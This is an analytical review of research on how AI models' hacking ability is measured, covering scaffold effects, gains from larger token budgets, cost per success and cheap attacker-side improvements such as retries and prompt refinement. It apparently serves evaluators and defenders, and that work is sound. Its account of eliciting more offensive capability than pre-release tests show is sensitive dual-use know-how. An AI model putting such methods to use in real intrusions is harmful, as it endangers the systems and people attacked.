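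Petrov and Volkov recommend such prizes as a cheap addition to in-house testing. However, they invited nine start-ups that build offensive AI tools and none accepted, although CAI's team volunteered. Companies with the best scaffolds may have no reason to show them, and criminals certainly don't, so even an open competition gives only a lower bound on what better scaffolds can achieve.

### XBOW and GPT-5

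In August 2025 a company claimed to have overturned OpenAI's pre-release result for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the reasoning version of GPT-5 did about as well as the older o3 on more than 100 public CTFs, measured over 12 attempts. Without hints, it solved none of five simulated networks in 30 attempts at each. OpenAI placed GPT-5 below its High threshold but warned that the results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability", because better scaffolds or elicitation could raise them substantially.

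Eight days later XBOW, which sells an automated platform for penetration testing (authorised attacks to find weaknesses), announced that its platform had brought out hacking skill that OpenAI's tests had missed. de Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, report that the success rate on XBOW's internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%. On live targets, the agent broke into nearly twice as many systems as before in the same time.

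But XBOW had kept its platform the same and changed the model. The 55% came from a combination of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models, and the 79% came from GPT-5. The 24 points measure how much better GPT-5 was than that combination under XBOW's conditions. Measuring what the platform added would require running GPT-5 in a plain loop on the same targets, and XBOW reported no such run. OpenAI's scores can't substitute for one because they come from different tasks. XBOW also had a commercial reason to credit the platform.

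Part of XBOW's claim bears on scaffolds. De Moor and Ziegler write that GPT-5 beat every earlier model they had integrated and that o3 had been a disappointment, while OpenAI had found the two about equal. So a difference between models can appear in one set-up and not in another. But this difference also appeared without XBOW's platform. Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, tested GPT-5 before release with a limit of 50 turns per challenge. GPT-5 solved several challenges that o3 had failed. It solved 8 of the 14 medium challenges and none of the four hard ones. Irregular judged it smarter than earlier models but not yet a dependable offensive tool.

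OpenAI's own results are better evidence that its set-up held GPT-5 back. On the simulated networks, the smaller GPT-5 mini did noticeably better than the full model. It solved one network twice without hints and, with hints, was the first model to solve the hardest. OpenAI thought this was probably because the full model typically produced shorter solutions. A scaffold that made the full model keep working might have removed the difference.

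A year later Semgrep, a vendor of code-scanning software, ran the comparison that XBOW had left out. *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) reports results on 144 human-confirmed flaws in four codebases, all of a common type that lets a web user open other people's records by changing an identifier. With a standard prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol found 24.7% of them. The share it found varied by a factor of 6.5 across three scaffolds, a larger factor than separated any two models that Semgrep ran with the standard prompt.

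This is the largest recent scaffold effect measured with the model held constant, and the model is much stronger than GPT-4. But one of the scaffolds Semgrep tested is its own product, which uses the company's experience in code analysis to choose what the model reads. The test also covers only one type of flaw and requires the source code, which attackers of a commercial website rarely have. Semgrep adds that its rule for matching reports to known flaws affected the numbers enough that it is rerunning the tests.

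### Can small models match Mythos Preview?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and it restricted access to the model. The boldest case for scaffolds came in May, when the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) that a smaller, cheaper model needed more scaffolding but was "also just as good". If he was right, a pre-release test of a small model could miss almost everything that matters.

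His source was a test by AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester, notes that Schneier apparently advises the company. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave two of Anthropic's showcase discoveries to small, inexpensive models. One was a 17-year-old buffer overflow in the operating system FreeBSD, and the other was a subtle 27-year-old error in how a related system, OpenBSD, compares the numbers on network packets. All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, but only one of the eight fully worked out the OpenBSD flaw.

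The models had a lot of help. Fort, AISLE's chief scientist, gave them only the faulty function rather than the whole system, and explained where the function's data came from. The OpenBSD prompt, as quoted in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, included an instruction to consider how two named comparisons behave when sequence numbers wrap around, which is most of the answer. When a critic suggested also testing the repaired FreeBSD function, most of the models reported a flaw there too, so they had not shown that they could recognise the real one. Fort published this result and acknowledged that the tests did not show small models finding such flaws on their own.

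Mythos Preview had worked under different conditions. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple scaffold in which Claude Code received a program and a short request to find a flaw in it. Many copies ran in parallel, each starting from a different file, and the files the model had rated most promising went first. A final copy checked the reports. Anthropic ran this scaffold about a thousand times on OpenBSD for less than $20,000 and found the 27-year-old flaw along with several dozen other problems.

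Several groups then repeated the test with less help. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, received the whole faulty file and a plain request to find the vulnerability. They almost always failed. Vidoc Security, another vendor, used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in an open-source coding agent, where the model first divided the file into pieces and a separate agent then examined each one. Its *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports that both models found the FreeBSD flaw every time and that Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw every time. AISLE built a three-stage scanner that writes a briefing on each file, looks for flaws and then reviews its own findings. In *System Over Model*, Fort tested it on the FreeBSD file with six models.

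| Test | What the model received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | The faulty function, background and hints | Found by 8 of 8 models | Fully by 1 model, partly by another |
| Semgrep | The faulty file, no hints | Main finding in 2 of 40 runs, incomplete | Main finding in 1 of 40 runs, incomplete |
| Vidoc Security | The faulty file, which the model divided up | 6 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs, all with Opus 4.6 |
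| Fort, scanner | The faulty file, prompts tuned to memory errors | 13 of 18 runs | No result reported |

Opus 4.6 provides the most useful comparison. It missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs but found it in all three of Vidoc's runs, which divided up the file. The two companies used different prompts and scoring, but scoring alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Dividing up files also used much more computation, with 42 agents for the FreeBSD file alone. Both companies had already told the model which file to examine, and the FreeBSD kernel has about 35,000 files.

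The scanner also reduced false alarms. When Fort had prompted GPT-OSS-20b directly, the model, the smallest in AISLE's tests, reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function in all three runs. In the scanner, it correctly reported no flaw in the repaired file all three times.

### False alarms, unknown flaws and working attacks

False alarms become the main problem when nobody tells the model where to look. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open models. Both runs missed the known flaw at first, and one model had hallucinated a safety check that wasn't in the code. Repeated runs on the faulty file alone usually found the flaw, so the misses were partly bad luck. But one model's 30 final reports contained only one real defect, which was not the known flaw. The researcher then added a stage in which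 the same model had to trace whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw. This stage cut the 30 reports to 5, and in separate checks it kept the known flaw every time. An attacker with limited time to check reports would gain a lot from that change, but a test that counts only flaws found would not measure this gain.

Previously unknown flaws are the best test of AISLE's claim, because nobody can give hints about them. Fort ran the scanner over the whole FreeBSD kernel with one of OpenAI's cheapest models, and hundreds of reports remained after the scanner's own review. He examined the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants and found that several were real bugs. All the scanning and testing cost less than $100. AISLE's commercial system has a stronger record. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts three publicly credited FreeBSD vulnerabilities each for AISLE and Anthropic.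 For the April 2026 release of the encryption library OpenSSL, he counts five for AISLE and one for Anthropic.

These counts show that a good system with widely available models can find serious flaws that others missed, but not how much the scaffold contributed, because AISLE also fine-tunes some of its models, employs security experts and had worked on OpenSSL for months. Anthropic's public count was also incomplete, since fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the company had found by April had been fully patched.

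People who have used Mythos Preview disagree about how much better it is at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* calls the size of the advance unclear. XBOW strongly credited its platform in 2025, but its *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes the model as substantially better than earlier ones at finding possible vulnerabilities, especially from source code.

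There is much less disagreement about turning flaws into working attacks. Carlini and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the same task of exploiting known flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, likewise found that other models could spot an interesting bug but stopped before combining several bugs into an attack. Fort does not claim that AISLE matches Mythos Preview at turning flaws into attacks.

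None of the small-model tests measured whether a scaffold could close that gap. Fort asked his models to describe an attack on the FreeBSD flaw but gave them no tools to build one, and Vidoc did not attempt Anthropic's full exploit. The evidence that scaffolds can make up for a weaker model therefore covers only the search for flaws, where many inexpensive attempts and a good filter help a lot. An evaluator who wants to rule out working attacks by a small model would need to test the model with a debugger, a running target and many attempts, as Project Zero did with GPT-4 Turbo in 2024.

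## The case for gains that grow with compute

On a third view, extra compute is the largest source of ability that pre-release tests miss. An attacker needs skill to build a better scaffold but only money to use more tokens. Evaluators have to pay for hundreds of attempts, so they stop each one at a fixed number of tokens. An attacker who cares about one target can let an attempt run twenty times as long by changing one number in a configuration file.

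Hacking is well suited to long runs because an agent can check its own results and keep searching. Human intruders also work this way, sometimes for weeks.

AISI, whose studies supply most of the evidence for this view, also claims that newer models use long runs better than older ones, so a test with a fixed cap misses more with each generation. It adds that tokens keep getting cheaper, so a budget that few people would pay for at release may later be within a criminal's means. Falling prices matter most for models with public weights, because developers cannot withdraw them.

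### The trial with Irregular

Until late 2025, large compute budgets were mostly wasted. Models lost track of what they had tried and failed to recover from mistakes, so their success rates levelled off early. In the trial published in March 2026, AISI and Irregular checked whether this was still true. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on part of its private set of cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

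Runs this long depend on compaction, which replaces older turns with a summary. An agent normally re-reads the record of its attempt at every turn, and that text counts toward the token budget each time. With a record of 100,000 tokens, a budget of 50 million lasts only about 500 turns. In McFadyen and colleagues' main experiments, the smallest context window was 200,000 tokens, and the scaffold compacted the record when it passed 130,000. The agent loses whatever the summary leaves out, so if it fails to note down a password, it has to find it again.

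Larger budgets raised success rates for both older and newer models, and the newer ones gained more. AISI and Irregular concluded that recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved 8% of AISI's tasks only with more than 10 million tokens. That is about six tasks at most, since the suite has only 70 to 80, but they were among the harder ones, and a rule-out argument depends on the hardest tasks.

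Every attempt in AISI's trial cost less than $60. Irregular's average cost per attempt ranged from less than $1 on easier challenges to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and approached $100 on a few of the hardest. At AISI's average of $10, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. A developer or a government can afford that, so money alone doesn't justify a low cap on tasks of this kind.

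Each organisation used the same type of scaffold for all the models in its trial, which suggests that the difference between older and newer models came from the models themselves. AISI could not say how much of the overall gain depended on the scaffold. It also warned that its samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

### What each doubling adds

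AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, which means that each doubling added about the same number of percentage points:

s(B) = s(B₀) + g × log₂(B / B₀)

Here s is the success rate, B the budget, B₀ the starting budget and g the gain per doubling. For example, AISI and Irregular imagine a model whose success rate rises from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those points, so g is about 5.4 percentage points. The model would reach 10% with 4 million tokens, 16% with 8 million, 21% with 16 million and 27% with 32 million. Doubling the budget from 2 to 4 million takes 2 million extra tokens, while doubling it from 32 to 64 million takes 32 million extra for the same gain.

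If gains follow this pattern, no spending cap that a tester could afford would be high enough to capture all of them, but each further gain costs twice as much as the last. In this example, an attacker who spent ten times as much as the tester would gain about 18 points.

The straight line must flatten by the time the success rate reaches 100%, and it may flatten well before that. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured four agent systems on four benchmarks, none specific to hacking, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept improving, but the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens peaked and then shrank. If hacking agents behave the same way, extending AISI's line far beyond 50 million tokens would overstate what an attacker could gain.

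### Cost per success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting cost per success alongside the success rate. This is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $1 per attempt, a model that succeeds 2% of the time costs an attacker only $50 per success, even though its low success rate may make it look harmless. Irregular considers the measure most relevant to attackers who can choose among many targets, retry without consequences and need only occasional successes.

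The measure can also help testers choose a cap. These invented figures show how it changes with the budget:

| Token cap | Average cost of an attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $1 | 2% | $50 |
| 20 million | $4 | 20% | $20 |
| 50 million | $9 | 30% | $30 |

Almost every attempt ends too early to succeed under the lowest cap, while under the highest, a lot of money goes on attempts in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or is pursuing an approach that won't work. AISI and Irregular found that cost per success fell and then rose in this way on their own difficult challenges. They suggest that evaluators look for the cap with the lowest cost per success, which is 20 million tokens in this example.

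Cost per success is a good way to estimate what a patient attacker would spend, but a poor way to set the token cap for a rule-out argument. A tester who stopped at 20 million tokens would report a 20% success rate for a model that can reach 30%, and an attacker with one chance at a valuable target would pay the extra $5. Cost per success also cannot be calculated for a model that never succeeds, because there are no successes to divide by. After ten failures at $10 each, the true success rate could still be one in four, or $40 per success.

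Evaluators can save money by running fewer repeats instead of shortening each attempt. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that keeps an evaluation running where the results are uncertain and stops it where the estimates are stable.

### Capability as a curve

*More compute, more capability*, AISI's follow-up study from mid-2026, covered mathematics, medicine, software and general academic questions as well as hacking. In it, AISI proposed that evaluators report a curve of success against budget instead of a single score. The technical paper by McFadyen and colleagues gives the details. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, the curves of all ten models were still rising at 50 million tokens.

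The threshold for "still rising" was low, however. McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as rising if it gained at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling. Each model made 355 attempts, so two successes between 25 and 50 million tokens would have been enough. The result rules out a completely flat curve, but some of the ten curves could have been nearly flat. The evidence of remaining gains is stronger for the latest models, which AISI reports scored higher still with budgets above 100 million tokens.

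The claim that newer models gain more has strong support on these tasks. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each model's curve rose once the model had begun to succeed, and compared that steepness with its release date. The rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 means that every newer model had a steeper curve than every older one. The correlation was 0.6 on two of the other benchmarks and close to zero or weakly positive on the remaining three.

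*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, is more cautious. It finds that the largest useful budget has grown over time, but finds no consistent trend in the gain per token. This may be compatible with the previous result, because MIRI also finds that larger models gain more per token on harder and longer tasks, and much of hacking consists of such tasks.

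McFadyen and colleagues also examined what had improved between o3, released in April 2025, and Mythos Preview, released a year later. According to their fitted estimates, Mythos Preview was about 49 percentage points more likely than o3 to solve a capture-the-flag task of average difficulty in at least two of five attempts. On the tasks each model could solve, Mythos Preview's attempts succeeded about 22 percentage points more often, and it wrote about a quarter as many tokens per success. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

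An attacker's chance of success also depends on whether they spend the tokens on one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two on their non-hacking benchmarks. On TerminalBench, whose command-line tasks are the closest to hacking, splitting 10 million tokens among ten attempts raised the average chance of at least one success from 66% to 72%. With total budgets below about 5 million, one long attempt did better. Newer models gained less from splitting the tokens, and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts even at 10 million. Ten attempts of 5 million tokens are therefore a poor substitute for one attempt of 50 million when testing what a recent model can do.

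### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI's explanation for the smooth curves is that the tokens a task requires grow with the time a skilled person needs for it. It took 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and found the cheapest successful run on each by any of the models tested. The relation between tokens and human time follows a power law:

tokens = a × (human time)^b

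AISI's fitted exponent b is roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If b is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens, and if b is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many. Each increase in the token budget therefore puts longer tasks within reach. A fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first, so a model may fail them even if it has the skill.

AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. The increase from an hour to a week is steeper than the fitted exponent implies. A working week is about 40 times as long as an hour, so with an exponent of 1, a week-long task should take about 40 times as many tokens as an hour-long one, rather than a thousand times as many. The rule therefore gives an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

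Better models can also complete a task with fewer tokens. In May 2026, AISI's suite contained six tasks that it estimated would take an expert eight hours or more. By the rule of thumb, each should have needed far more than 2.5 million tokens. AISI reports that Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. A larger budget could therefore add almost nothing to these models' scores on the longest tasks in the suite, though harder tests might still reveal a large gain.

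### Time horizons at two budgets

The effect of the token budget looks largest when evaluators express it as a time horizon. AISI estimates that frontier models' 80% time horizon on its cyber tasks rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. A budget 20 times as large makes the horizon about seven times as long, or about 1.6 times as long for each doubling.

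The token budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving. For models released over the preceding year, AISI's frontier trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* puts the corresponding doubling times at 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. An evaluator who followed only the smaller-budget results would expect dangerous abilities to arrive later than they do.

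The 14-hour estimate is shaky. The longest task in AISI's suite in May took 12 hours, and AISI had few human timings for the six longest tasks. It wrote then that success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap were too high for it to calculate horizons. The follow-up used a penalised fit, a statistical method that keeps a curve from taking extreme values when the data barely constrain it. Unless AISI had added longer tasks for the follow-up, 14 hours is longer than any task it tested. The horizon clearly grew a lot with the budget, but the factor of seven could be quite wrong.

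The low-budget estimate may also be biased. AISI applied the cap by counting any success that came after it as a failure. METR (2026) points out that one long run can stand in for shorter ones only if the agent would behave the same way with a smaller budget. An agent with 50 million tokens might begin with a thorough survey of the target, while one with 2.5 million might go straight for the likeliest flaw. Cutting off the long run would then understate what the model can do with a small budget, and so exaggerate the gain from a large one. METR does not know how large this effect is in practice.

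*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of attacking and defending agents, nevertheless considers this kind of comparison the most credible. Imposing a lower budget on a completed run keeps the model, the task and the run the same, so luck cannot create a difference between the two budgets. The best check would be to impose lower budgets on completed runs and also do separate short runs in which the agent is told its budget.

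### Whole attacks on a simulated network

Capture-the-flag tasks mostly test one skill at a time. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the token budget on longer attacks. It tested seven models, released from August 2024 to February 2026, on AISI's corporate network The Last Ones and on a seven-step attack against an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens increased performance by up to 59%. Performance again rose with the logarithm of the budget, with no plateau. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get this gain.

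With 10 million tokens, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones. With 100 million it completed 16, about six more, according to AISI's April report. GPT-4o, the oldest of the seven models, averaged 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens, about eight fewer than Opus 4.6 with the same budget.

Step counts can make an attack look closer to completion than it is. The best single run reached 22 of the 32 steps, but Folkerts and colleagues estimated that an expert would need about 6 hours to get that far and 14 hours to finish. AISI later raised its estimate for the whole range to 20 hours. On the industrial system, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

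AISI's April report shows how many runs stand behind each curve on The Last Ones. It includes two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview.

| Models | Runs up to 10 million tokens | Runs up to 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Sonnet 3.7 | 10 each | None |
| Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, Opus 4.5 | 15 each | 5 each |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 5 |
| Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Mythos Preview | 10 each | 10 each |

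GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.7 never had more than 10 million tokens, so this range provides no evidence that they would have gained less from a long run. The evidence that older models gain less comes from other tasks and mostly from models released in 2025 or later. For four more models, only five runs continued past 10 million tokens. If those runs happened to be better or worse than the rest, that alone would change the curve at that point.

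The strongest evidence from The Last Ones is AISI's finding that no model completed the full attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million, testers would have recorded no completions even for Mythos Preview, whose first checkpoint completed three of ten attempts with 100 million. A developer could have used that result to argue that the model lacked this capability.

But more tokens don't always help. McFadyen and colleagues found that two of five models levelled off on The Last Ones before 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, while the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint had already completed most of the steps. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint was still improving at 100 million.

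GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts on Zero Energy, the harder range, which GPT-5.6 Sol never solved. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computation. A better model can thus cheaply complete a task that an older one failed to complete. Irregular likewise found that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on real software and hardware cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's at the same price per token. Even so, most of Irregular's medium and hard challenges went unsolved by both models.

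MIRI estimates that a model needs about 25 times as much computation at run time to match one trained with ten times as much computation, which also suggests a limit to the gains from run-time computation. MIRI adds that the best performance still requires more of both, because the better-trained model scores higher at any given amount of run-time computation.

### Where longer runs add little

METR saw only modest benefit beyond 5 million tokens on its mostly software-related tasks, and AISI's software results are similar. Raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%, but most of the gain came early. McFadyen and colleagues found that going from 7.3 to 10 million tokens added 1.3 points on TerminalBench. Going from 16 to 30 million added 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing and extending real programs.

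*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (January 2026) also found early limits to gains on hacking tasks. Among the tasks its models could solve, mainly those in InterCode-CTF, the vast majority of successes came within 2.5 million tokens, and gains slowed markedly after 150,000. This fits AISI's relation between task length and tokens, because InterCode-CTF's high-school exercises are short. A test made up of easy tasks can therefore suggest that a model has no more to gain from extra tokens, even when it would gain a lot on harder tasks.

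AISI thinks the more important difference is feedback. An agent that can run its code or test its exploit gets a signal about whether to keep trying, whereas an agent that gives medical advice does not. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the token budget on the medical benchmark HealthBench from 16,000 to 10 million, the average score rose by 0.3 points.

They also tested the effect of feedback on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Repeated answers added 25 points when models could see whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they couldn't. In AISI's capture-the-flag tests, the agent does learn whether it has succeeded. A real attacker often gets an equally clear signal, such as an administrator's command prompt. But an intruder who needs to stay hidden may never learn which action alerted the defenders, so more tokens may help much less with avoiding detection.

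Defenders seem to benefit less from large budgets. In *Beyond Success Rate*, success on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, rose with spending, though unevenly. On BOTS v1, where agents investigate attacks from security records, more expensive runs did not necessarily score higher, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the best result at a comparatively low cost. If that pattern holds more widely, cheaper computation could favour attackers over defenders.

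None of these studies establishes how much of the gain on hacking tasks comes from compute alone. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold in their main experiments, and the cyber runs used a similar one. A scaffold that kept better notes might let an agent solve the same tasks with fewer tokens, so the curve would rise earlier and flatten sooner. It might also keep the agent from losing track of its work late in a run, so the curve would rise for longer. Testers could separate the effect of compute from that of the scaffold by running the same models with several scaffolds at each budget, with and without compaction.

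## What an attacker with a small budget can add

AISI's curves describe an attacker who buys more tokens and changes nothing else. A more persistent attacker would use each failure to improve the agent before trying again. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) argues that a fixed test misses this attacker, because it measures one version of the agent and the victim will face a later one. A budget of 8 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip, which the paper prices at under $36, was enough to raise a modest open model's success rate on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40%.

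Wei and colleagues assumed that the attacker gets no help from human experts or stronger models, because they wanted to isolate the risk that comes from the released model itself. A real attacker would take such help, for example by training the model on the successes of larger ones. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) did this with 486 successful runs. In the United States, liability law may require developers to consider foreseeable modifications of their models.

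### Why hacking suits repeated improvement

One of the argument's two premises is that hacking gives a clear signal of success, so an attacker's software can separate successful attempts from failed ones without human review. A programming agent, by contrast, can pass every test and still leave a fault in the software, so somebody has to review its work.

This premise holds better for some kinds of hacking than for others. A search for unknown flaws often produces only a written claim that a flaw exists, and most such claims in the FreeBSD scans were false alarms. Even with a reliable signal, the agent learns only that it failed, not what to change.

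The other premise is that success earns money. Ransomware victims alone pay attackers an estimated billion dollars or more a year, and many companies pay rewards to people who report flaws legally. Someone who expects to earn thousands from one intrusion can keep paying for attempts long after an evaluator would have stopped.

### Five ways to improve the agent

Wei and colleagues varied five things. The simplest was the number of attempts, each of which starts the task afresh. They also varied the length of an attempt, counted in rounds in which the agent gives one command and sees its output. A third was prompt refinement, in which the model reads the record of its last failed attempt and writes down one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try in the next.

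The other two methods use computation before the attack rather than during it. In self-training, the attacker fine-tunes the model on its own successful attempts at practice tasks. In workflow refinement, the model rewrites the part of the scaffold that controls how the agent reasons and uses its tools. The attacker tests each new version on practice tasks and keeps the best.

Evaluators report the effect of repeated attempts as pass@k. Making exactly k attempts and checking whether any of them worked would give a noisy estimate. Evaluators therefore make a larger number of runs, n, count the successes, c, and calculate how often a random choice of k runs would include at least one success:

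pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 of 12 runs, so pass@1 is 25%. Of the C(12, 3) = 220 ways to choose three runs, C(9, 3) = 84 include only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 84/220, or about 62%.

A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks, so its pass@3 depends on how the successes are spread across them. If an agent solves each of two tasks in 3 of 12 runs, its average pass@1 is 25% and its average pass@3 is 62%. If it solves one task in 6 of 12 runs and never solves the other, its average pass@1 is still 25%, but its average pass@3 is only 45%, because retries help only with tasks that the agent can sometimes solve.

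### What $36 bought

Wei and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 2024 model with public weights, in a scaffold from New York University. They used InterCode-CTF, the high-school exercises that Palisade had re-tested in 2024, and two harder benchmarks. They removed ten broken tasks from InterCode-CTF, set 54 aside for practice and used the other 36 as the test. With one attempt of up to 20 rounds, the average success rate was 58%. A relative gain of 40% raises that to about 81%, an increase of 23 percentage points. The $36 covered all 36 tasks, about a dollar each.

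The paper's counts of failed tasks show which methods produced the gain.

| Method | What 8 GPU-hours allow | Average number of the 36 tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt of 20 rounds | – | 19.8 |
| Longer attempts | 40 rounds, after which gains stop (2.5 GPU-hours) | 20.9 with 30 rounds |
| Repeated attempts | Up to 33 attempts | 29.0 after 10 attempts |
| Prompt refinement | Up to 15 attempts | 29.3 after 10 attempts |
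| Self-training | One round of training (7.1 GPU-hours) | 19.2 |
| Workflow refinement | About 3 revisions | 22.8 after 2 revisions |

(The runs that measured repeated attempts started from 20.9 tasks, which matches the 0.58 baseline.)

Wei and colleagues conclude that prompt refinement carries the highest risk. But after ten attempts it led plain retries by only a third of a task, and its lead never reached a full task. Retries alone raised the score by 39%. The gains also shrank quickly, from 3.6 tasks on the second attempt to 0.3 on the tenth.

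Some developers' tests would therefore have captured almost all of this gain. According to Wei and colleagues' survey of earlier evaluations, OpenAI measured o3 over 12 attempts and Anthropic measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet over 30. The 40% is a gain over a single attempt, so a tester who already reports pass@12 should not add it to that score. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers raise the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and show that it has.

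The two methods that prepare the agent in advance did much less. Workflow refinement let the agent solve three more tasks after two revisions, and had added no more by the ninth. The failure counts don't show that self-training helped on a single run, though the paper presents it as a success and its pass@k chart shows the trained model ahead of the original on the test tasks. The training set had only 33 successful attempts, and longer training made the model repeat itself more. Wallace and colleagues put far more effort into fine-tuning gpt-oss and also gained little on cyber tasks.

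The model solved few tasks on the two harder benchmarks. In a single attempt, it solved an average of 2.6 of the 40 tasks in Cybench, which come from professional competitions, and 6.5 of the 200 university-level tasks in NYU CTF. Raising the limit from 20 to 30 rounds changed these figures by less than half a task. On NYU CTF, the higher limit reduced the number of attempts that ran out of rounds from 107 to about 73. But attempts that failed because the agent broke the required format or overfilled its context window rose from 49 to 92, so the extra rounds mostly replaced one kind of failure with another. Retries raised scores on both benchmarks, with diminishing returns, but the 40% figure comes only from the school-level exercises.

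The result also comes from just 36 exercises. Wei and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the runs and keeping the exercises fixed, so the intervals show how much the result would vary if someone repeated the experiment on the same exercises, but not how much it would vary on others.

### When the target remembers

An attacker can retry against some targets but not others. A login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords is stateful, because the attacker cannot undo earlier guesses. A program copied to the attacker's private computer is non-stateful, because the attacker can restore it after every failure or work on many copies at once.

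An attacker gets only one attempt against a stateful target, which rules out the two methods that produced the largest gains. The attacker can still make that attempt longer or prepare the agent in advance, but in the experiment those options added at most three tasks.

Many real intrusions would fall between a single attempt and unlimited retries. An attacker who obtains the same software the victim uses can practise on it privately before making one attempt on the live system. An attacker who doesn't care which organisation to rob can attack a hundred of them once each. Neither is as good as unlimited retries on the target, partly because a private copy lacks the victim's settings and passwords, but a test that allows only one attempt would understate what either attacker can do.

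The result of a single attempt also depends partly on chance. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four small or older models 100 times each against the same undefended server with three deliberately weak services. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a smaller relative of Wei and colleagues' model, fully succeeded in 25 runs and declared the job finished too early in 52 others. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite succeeded in 85. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 61, and its other 39 runs ended because Anthropic's servers were overloaded. Erdem notes that earlier studies typically made between one and ten runs per model. A tester who ran a model like Qwen2.5-Coder-14B only once would have had a three in four chance of recording a failure.

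A live target limits retries only if it detects them. When AISI ran AI agents against a staging copy of its own systems, one basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of their activity. An active defender can make a much larger difference. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an attacking agent on simulated networks with and without an AI agent defending them. On two networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every flag when there was no defender and none against the most effective defence. On a simulated company network, a defender running Claude Opus 4.6 slowed the attacker by a factor of three and cut the number of machines it took over by 45%. When a smaller model defended that network, the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

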